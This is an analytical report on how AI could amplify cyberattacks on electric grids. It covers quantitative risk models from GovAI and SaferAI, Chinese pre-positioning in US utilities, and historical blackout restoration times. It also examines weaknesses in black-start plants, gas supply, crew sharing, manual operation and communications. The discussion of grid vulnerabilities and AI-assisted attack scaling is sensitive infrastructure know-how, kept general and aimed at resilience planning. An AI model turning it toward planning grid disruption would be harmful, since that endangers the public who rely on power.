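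### Chinese hackers in American utilities

China has spent years breaking into American infrastructure, including energy systems, to gain access it could use later. Security specialists call this pre-positioning. The best-known campaign is by Volt Typhoon, a group linked to the Chinese state. According to CSIS, some experts believe that defenders may never fully remove it from American energy and other systems. None of these intrusions has caused an outage.

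Pre-positioning is good evidence that China has part of the operational capacity GovAI describes, because breaking into a range of organisations and staying there for years takes many skilled people. But the public evidence does not show how many of these intrusions reached control systems, or whether the hackers have learned to operate those systems, as Sandworm had to in Ukraine.

CSIS considers the campaign a sign that China is willing to disrupt American infrastructure early in a future conflict. That conclusion is reasonable, since keeping access to a small utility has little value for ordinary spying. The lack of outages is harder to interpret, because outsiders would see the same thing whether the hackers were deterred by fear of retaliation, were waiting for a war, or couldn't yet cause the damage they want.

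If fear of retaliation holds China back, stronger AI would change little in peacetime. In a war, AI could help Chinese hackers use the access they already have at many companies. Finding and removing the hackers beforehand would reduce that danger, whatever they intend.

### Ten billion dollars instead of a hundred

GovAI regards grid attacks that cause $10 billion of damage as qualitatively easier. It suggests such attacks may be more useful for setting capability thresholds, the levels of AI ability at which a developer has to add safeguards.

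At $143 per person-day, $10 billion corresponds to 70 million person-days without power, such as 10 million people for a week or 70 million for a day. The one-day blackout would be about three times the size of the one in Spain and Portugal. An attacker who could start a blackout that large would not have to spend a week preventing crews from restoring power. This may be the biggest practical difference between the two scenarios, because operators have usually restarted undamaged grids within a day.

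Even so, the attack would be 1,000 times larger than the 2015 attack in Ukraine. Kevin Mandia, the founder of Mandiant, told Axios that he expected a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because it makes no sense for attackers to use their best tools on everything. Such an attack would be closer to the $10 billion scenario, or smaller.

The expansion of the US grid for AI data centres is giving adversaries more to attack, Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior official at the US Energy Department, said in McDonnell (2026), *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*. CSIS reports that NERC estimates the American grid gains about 60 vulnerable points a day, or some 22,000 a year. More connections make it easier to find a way in somewhere. But if much of the new capacity consists of small sites, an attacker has to disrupt more of them to cut the same amount of power. A team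 of AI agents could handle attacks on many sites better than a team of people could.

### SaferAI's model of the risk

GovAI examined one very large attack. In a companion report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, it noted that there are few published models of how AI hacking abilities might lead to harm. One of the exceptions is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring AI risks. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, including two on electric utilities. Its acknowledgements list Van der Merwe among the advisers and reviewers, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

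Each model calculates the expected harm per year by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

The clearest example is their model of ransomware attacks on small companies. They assume that, without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 6.4 per cent chance of success, and each successful attack causes about $800,000 of damage. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year.

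Because the four numbers are multiplied together, AI could make attacks considerably more harmful without a dramatic effect on any one of them. If it raised each by 20 per cent, the expected harm would roughly double. If it raised each by half, the expected harm would be about five times as large.

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into stages, all of which must succeed. They estimate the probability of each stage given that the attacker has completed the one before, and then how these probabilities change when the attacker uses an AI model that can solve certain benchmark tasks. Because every estimate is uncertain, they run the calculation many times with different values, which gives a range of possible harm.

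### The results for electric utilities

The smaller of the two grid models covers a regional utility with about 500,000 customers. A successful attack cuts power to tens of thousands of them for several hours to several days. The larger model covers a company with seven to nine million customers, about a million of whom lose power.

Both are far smaller than GovAI's scenario. If each of the million customers represents 2.5 people, the outage would have to last 280 days to reach 700 million person-days. A one-day outage would cost about $360 million at GovAI's rate.

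In both grid models, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected harm. The increase was larger at saturation, the point at which AI can reliably do every task in the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues warn against using their exact figures for decisions, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

In the two models, the number of attackers grew faster for the large utility than for the small one as AI improved, especially towards saturation. But successful attacks per year increased less against the large utility. AI seems to encourage more attackers to try the larger target without helping them succeed there as often. The estimates for the large utility were based on the assumption that the AI of 2025 could not yet help much with sophisticated attacks, but that a model at saturation could.

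The October 2025 results are now out of date. They assumed a model that solved 55 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5 per cent of those in BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. The BountyBench score already came from an older model. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would have grown about eightfold between October 2025 and December 2026. The results for saturation therefore probably reflect current models better, although neither benchmark tests whether a model can operate a grid.

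### Simulated experts and missing attackers

For the grid models, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds and estimate how much AI would help attackers. One human specialist checked the answers for implausible values. Only the ransomware model used estimates from a panel of human experts, which had nine members.

The simulated experts also gave estimates for the ransomware model, which can be compared with those of the human experts. The two groups' probabilities of success were similar, differing by less than 6 per cent on average. They disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. Overall, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the simulated estimates for the grid are similarly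 low, the models understate how much AI helps attackers. The human experts could also have been wrong, because no one has data linking benchmark scores to real attacks.

Some of the models' assumptions instead raise the estimated risk: attackers have full access to the AI, without working safeguards, and defences do not improve. Since then, the White House has launched Gold Eagle, a programme that uses frontier AI to find and fix flaws before adversaries can exploit them, according to S&P Global (2026). The programme might make attacks less likely to succeed, though utilities would still need time to install the fixes.

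The models also cannot show whether AI would let amateurs black out a city, because both grid scenarios assume attackers from leading cyber-capable institutions, the second-highest level on a five-level scale. Murray and colleagues excluded amateur attacks on infrastructure as unrealistic. They also assumed the attackers want to avoid full-scale retaliation, so a war could change the results more than a better AI model would.

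*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses similar multiplication to estimate the extra harm from a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and compares the result with a legal benchmark of $1 billion. It calculates the number of additional attacks as a fraction of the current number, but warns that this number may come to depend on AI capabilities rather than the number of attackers. For a grid attack, that would mean a few people directing many AI agents, as in the 2025 espionage campaign.

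This kind of multiplication doesn't work for the attack GovAI describes, because there has never been a $100 billion grid attack and any multiple of zero is zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for new types of attack, and say that rare disasters, which could account for much of the expected harm, need a separate model. An estimate for the $100 billion attack would have to start with how many states could coordinate it and what might lead one of them to carry it out.

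## Which assumptions about quick recovery are weakest

In nine of the ten blackouts below, nearly all customers had power again within two weeks, and usually within four days. The exception is Ukraine under missile attack, where operators restarted the grid quickly but then had to ration power for months.

| Blackout | People affected | Restoration time | Full recovery | What brought power back |
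|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2012 (accident) | 620 million | 12 hours | Soon after | Restarting an undamaged grid |
| Eastern US, 2012 (Hurricane Sandy) | 8.5 million customers | 99% within two weeks | Unclear | Repairs, with crews from 80 utilities |
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 225,000 customers | Up to 6 hours | Almost a year | Switching by hand |
| Kyiv, 2016 (cyberattack) | 100,000 to 560,000 (estimates) | 1¼ hours | Unclear | Switching by hand |
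| Texas, 2021 (cold weather) | 4.5 million | 3 to 4 days | Unclear | Power plants returning to service |
| Ukraine, November 2022 (missiles) | Most of the country | About 2 days, then rationing | Not reached during the war | Restarting the grid, then repairs |
| North Carolina, 2022 (sabotage) | 45,000 customers | 4 days | Unclear | Repairs |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 (accident) | 55 million | 18 hours in Spain, 12 in Portugal | 26 hours in Spain | Neighbours' power and black-start plants |
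| Berlin, September 2025 (sabotage) | 50,000 customers | 60 hours | Unclear | Other routes, then repairs |
| Berlin, January 2026 (sabotage) | More than 100,000 | 100 hours | Months | Other routes and a temporary line |

In each case, operators had an advantage that a serious cyberattack might take away. The Ukrainian crews of 2015 could reconnect to live lines, Spain's operators could trust their controls, and the utilities hit by Sandy had help from places the storm didn't reach. These restoration times are a fair guide to the next blackout only if operators still have such advantages.

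Planners who expect a quick recovery usually make seven assumptions. The assumption that black-start plants will start and have fuel has the most measured evidence against it. No large cyberattack has tested the assumption that other utilities will send crews, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

### Black-start plants that did not start

Early on 15 February 2021, so many power plants had failed in the cold that Texas came within minutes of a complete blackout. Another four and a half minutes at the same low frequency would have disconnected about 17,000 more megawatts of generation, according to NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*. At that moment, six of the 28 units that Texas relied on to restart its grid were out of service or short of full power.

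Those failures removed only 14 per cent of the state's black-start capacity, which operators could perhaps have managed without. But over the whole storm, 23 of the 28 units had an outage, lost some output or failed to start. A restart would probably have lasted long enough for some of these other failures to matter too.

Texas Public Radio's *If The Texas Power Grid Had Gone Down* (2021) reports that Bill Magness, then head of the Texas grid operator, told the operator's board that a restart could have taken weeks or longer. His estimate, a judgement rather than the result of a published model, was longer than any national restart in the table, partly because Texas has few connections to neighbouring grids. Magness also gave a narrower count of failures, in which six of 13 plants were out for between four and 127 hours.

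Other regions have also had trouble with black-start units. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) reports that more than 150 black-start units in the eastern United States, with a combined capacity of 19,000 megawatts, had outages during a winter storm in December 2022. NERC does not give the total number of units, so these figures don't show a failure rate. Black-start attempts can also fail in mild weather, as they did in Spain and Portugal on a spring day. In South Australia in 2016, a black-start unit failed to start the next power plant.

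A 2018 FERC review gives some support to the assumption that utilities have enough black-start plants. It found that nine utilities, all volunteers, had verified that they had enough, even though some had lost units to retirement. But the tests that American rules require can end before the plant has started another one. FERC recommended that tests include starting the next plant where possible, and utilities that had done this used the results to correct their restoration plans.

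### Dependence on gas

All 28 Texan units used natural gas as their main fuel. Fuel problems affected 39 per cent of them during the storm, about twice the share that had trouble with frozen equipment. Texan gas production had fallen 70.1 per cent below its January average, according to FERC.

Gas and electricity depend on each other, because many power plants burn gas and some of the gas network runs on electricity. FERC's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023) points out that the simulation the Texas grid operator used to check that its black-start plants were sufficient assumed an uninterrupted gas supply. In the rest of the country, NERC found that several companies expected gas to keep flowing in the first stages of a restoration, but it could not find any analysis to support this.

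The assumption that power plants will have gas during a blackout may still be right in many places. Pipeline companies told NERC that they had backup power, and one could run certain delivery facilities on batteries for up to 36 hours. A blackout would also cut other customers' demand for gas, which might leave more for power plants, but NERC thought this too uncertain to rely on.

Gas contracts offer limited protection. Of the 79 companies that answered NERC's question, 42 per cent had no firm contract for gas supply, transport or both, so other customers could be supplied first in a shortage. Even a firm contract may not help in extreme cold, when a supplier can declare that circumstances beyond its control prevent delivery.

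About half of the black-start units NERC surveyed can burn a second fuel, usually oil, but few of their owners reported testing whether they can start on it. At least one unit has to start on gas before it can switch. The amount of fuel stored is another limit. Only three of the 11 regional coordinators surveyed set a minimum amount of backup fuel, enough for 12 to 16 hours. Restoring power in Spain took 18 hours with little damage, though a black-start plant may not need its backup fuel for that entire time.

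From its 2024 contracts onwards, the Texas grid operator requires plants to have enough backup fuel for 72 hours at full output, though it can grant exemptions if too few plants qualify. Plant owners told FERC that they often burn this fuel faster than trucks can replace it. One owner rebuilt its delivery ramps so that several trucks could unload at once.

NERC recommends minimum fuel stocks, regular tests on backup fuel, and restoration plans that electricity and gas companies write together. These plans would identify which gas facilities need power early so that black-start plants can keep running. The recommendations are voluntary, and progress has been slow. In 2018, FERC warned about reliance on a single fuel and called for firm contracts. Seven years later, NERC found that many companies still lacked such contracts.

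Hydroelectric plants and batteries do not need fuel deliveries, although batteries run down and reservoirs can be low. A grid with both gas and hydroelectric black-start plants is better prepared than one with twice as many gas plants.

### Whether other utilities would send crews

After Sandy, tens of thousands of workers from 80 utilities, some on the West Coast, came to help restore power. *Superstorm Sandy* (Stockton, 2016), a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, calls this help the main reason that power returned so quickly. It also explains why the same system, in which utilities send workers to help each other, might fail after a cyberattack.

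The utilities that sent crews knew that Hurricane Sandy would not hit them. Hackers can strike anywhere, so after a large cyberattack every chief executive might worry that their own company was next. Each company could reasonably keep its crews at home, even if that left the blacked-out region short of help. Governors would have the same reason to hold back their National Guard units.

Workers sent from other utilities may also lack the right skills. Putting up a power line is much the same job in California as in New York, but every utility has its own control systems, some of them old and poorly standardised. Stockton warns that a visitor who tries to repair an unfamiliar system can leave it unusable. But this variety also makes it harder to black out the whole country with one attack.

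No cyberattack has yet tested this argument. Outside cable specialists helped Berlin in January 2026, but that was after a fire in one city, and they did the same kind of work at home. The fear of being next would probably fade if days passed without another attack, but by then the blacked-out region would have gone through its hardest days without help.

Stockton suggests several remedies:

- Chief executives could use exercises such as GridEx to practise deciding whether to share crews when their own companies are at risk.
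- Utilities could agree on common skill standards for control-system specialists and try training them on one another's systems.
- They could list the jobs that visitors can do safely, which would free local specialists to repair the controls.
- National Guard units could train with their local utilities before an attack.

Military help is less certain, because the US armed forces' cyber teams would first have to protect defence networks. A small utility with one or two control-system specialists should therefore plan to manage the first week without outside help.

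### Running the grid by hand

The two regulators found the recovery plans of nine utilities thorough and highly detailed (FERC, 2016). That is evidence of good planning, but it does not show how long the plans would take to carry out.

All eight companies that FERC asked said they could restore power without their control-centre computers. They said they didn't need those computers to start the first plants or to join islands, the separately powered parts of the grid. Losing the computers would affect the later stages most because those need more coordination. Operators would also lose the software they use to check whether the grid could survive another failure.

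Manual operation has worked, but only on a small scale. Ukrainian crews restored about 50 substations in up to six hours in 2015. At that pace, the Spanish company e-distribución would need five and a half days to restore its nearly 1,100 substations. It has more staff than the Ukrainian companies sent out, which would shorten the job, but its crews would also have to restart a dead grid.

FERC advises utilities to arrange food, shelter and transport for field crews, and to give the control room a way to organise the readings that crews phone in. It also says important substations need backup power that lasts longer than their usual batteries, and that staff should practise all of this without their screens. These measures are cheap compared with new equipment, and they also help after a storm.

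### Telephones and data links

Workers need to be able to talk to one another to operate a grid by hand. During the 2025 blackout in Spain, only some companies' telephones kept working.

Links to fuel suppliers look even weaker. NERC found that black-start plants mostly reach their backup-fuel suppliers by email and landline, which are likely to fail in a large blackout. Only one plant reported a satellite link to its main supplier. NERC did not check whether companies test their backup links, so even the better-equipped companies may have undetected problems.

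FERC recommends backup voice systems that can handle the extra calls made during a manual restoration, and regular practice in using them. Governments would also have trouble communicating. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* predicts that an attack on several sectors would degrade digital communications, and notes that CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies in a crisis. It proposes an operations centre where officials from the main agencies and states would work in the same room. This would help them agree on priorities, but field crews would still need radios.

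### False readings and repeated attacks

Screens that show false readings are harder to deal with than blank ones, and there is little evidence that utilities are ready for them. Operators in the Plum Island exercise lost a day to a false alarm. In 2026, US agencies reported that Iranian hackers had changed the data on operators' screens at real facilities.

Stockton lists second sources for important readings, clean copies of control software, and simple fallback controls that hackers cannot reach. The fallback controls help only if the utility keeps staff who know how to use them, and those staff are easy to cut when nothing has gone wrong for years.

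An attacker may also come back. In a report that Stockton quotes, a NERC task force warned against a "false sense of security that there is only one wave of assault".

After the 2015 cyberattack that blacked out parts of Ukraine, a year passed before the next one, but in October 2022 hackers released data-wiping malware two days after cutting the power. It is therefore realistic to plan for a second attack within days. Attackers who can keep going for a week have so far appeared only in exercises.

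Stockton wants planners to assume repeated disruption from the start. That means checking each restored area before connecting it to the next and keeping some crews in reserve. Both measures slow the first restoration. The delay is worthwhile if they prevent a second collapse, but hospitals and water companies need to know about the delay when they decide how much fuel to store.

### Spare equipment

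The assumption that enough spares exist is sound for small losses, judging by the sabotage in the United States and Germany, but not for large ones, because heavy equipment can take two to four years to arrive and shared stocks are small. The National Research Council recommended shared spares and emergency replacements, partly at public expense.

Most cyberattacks would probably leave heavy equipment intact, so a planner with a limited budget should usually fix weaknesses in fuel supply and communications first. Spare equipment matters more to a utility with few other routes for its power, whatever causes the damage.

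### What AI changes

AI weakens the assumption that an attack will happen only once. An AI agent can keep trying for as long as someone pays for the computing, whereas human attackers get tired and have other work. In their August 2026 advisory, five US agencies judged that AI was already helping attackers adapt when defenders responded.

AI also weakens the assumption that attackers can disrupt only a few sites at a time. GovAI considers coordinating many skilled people the main limit on a very large attack, and AI agents could do some of that work. Disruption at more sites would put more strain on manual operation. It would also make it harder for utilities to lend each other crews, because their chief executives would have more reason to fear being attacked next.

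Defenders may also have less time to investigate. Polish investigators were able to spend more than three months on one small heat and power plant because the attack was over. If an intruder can change methods within hours, operators will have to decide whether to reconnect without yet understanding the attack. AI could also speed up the defenders' analysis, but there is no evidence yet from a real blackout about how much time it would save.

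An attacker's use of AI does not slow the physical work of recovery, such as building heavy equipment and delivering it by rail. AI also did not cause the fuel shortages and frozen machinery in Texas. Better black-start plants would therefore be worth paying for even if AI adds little to the threat.

In June, the acting head of CISA said that major disruptions to critical infrastructure are inevitable. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) reports the remark and describes a shift in American strategy from prevention towards resilience.

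### How long restoration would take

In the ranges below, "measured" means that the times come from real outages. "Estimated" means that they rest on calculations, exercises or expert judgement.

| Situation | Restoration time | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment sound, controls trusted | 2 hours to about a day (measured) | Usually within a day or two (measured) |
| Equipment sound, controls not trusted, local outage | 1 to 6 hours (measured, two attacks) | Up to almost a year (measured, one attack) |
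| Equipment sound, controls not trusted, whole region or country | 2 days to several weeks (estimated) | Months or longer (estimated) |
| Heavy equipment destroyed in a few places | Up to about 4 days (measured) | Weeks to months (measured) |
| Heavy equipment destroyed across a region | Some power within days, then rationing for months (estimated, partly from Ukraine) | 2 to 4 years (estimated) |

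The first range is the most reliable, because it comes from many national blackouts. O'Brien and colleagues list two hours for Pakistan in 2015 and a day each for Bangladesh in 2014 and Sudan in 2018. They give "days" for the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, while Texas Public Radio reports that it lasted a few hours. Both could be right, since power returned to some areas much sooner than to others. An isolated grid whose black-start plants are short of fuel could take far longer to restore, as Magness feared in Texas.

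The estimate for a whole region with untrusted controls is the least certain. Its lower end assumes that crews can switch most substations by hand and that the attackers do not return. Its upper end allows time for specialists to clean each substation before it rejoins the grid, and is consistent with DARPA's warning about restoration without new tools.

A hospital or waterworks with one day's fuel would have got through most of the accidental blackouts, but not Berlin's in January 2026. Berlin's commission wants essential services to be able to manage by themselves for ten days, which would cover every measured restoration in the table of ranges and the shorter part of the estimated range. Storing fuel for longer than that soon becomes impractical, and a delivery arrangement that works without telephones would be more useful.
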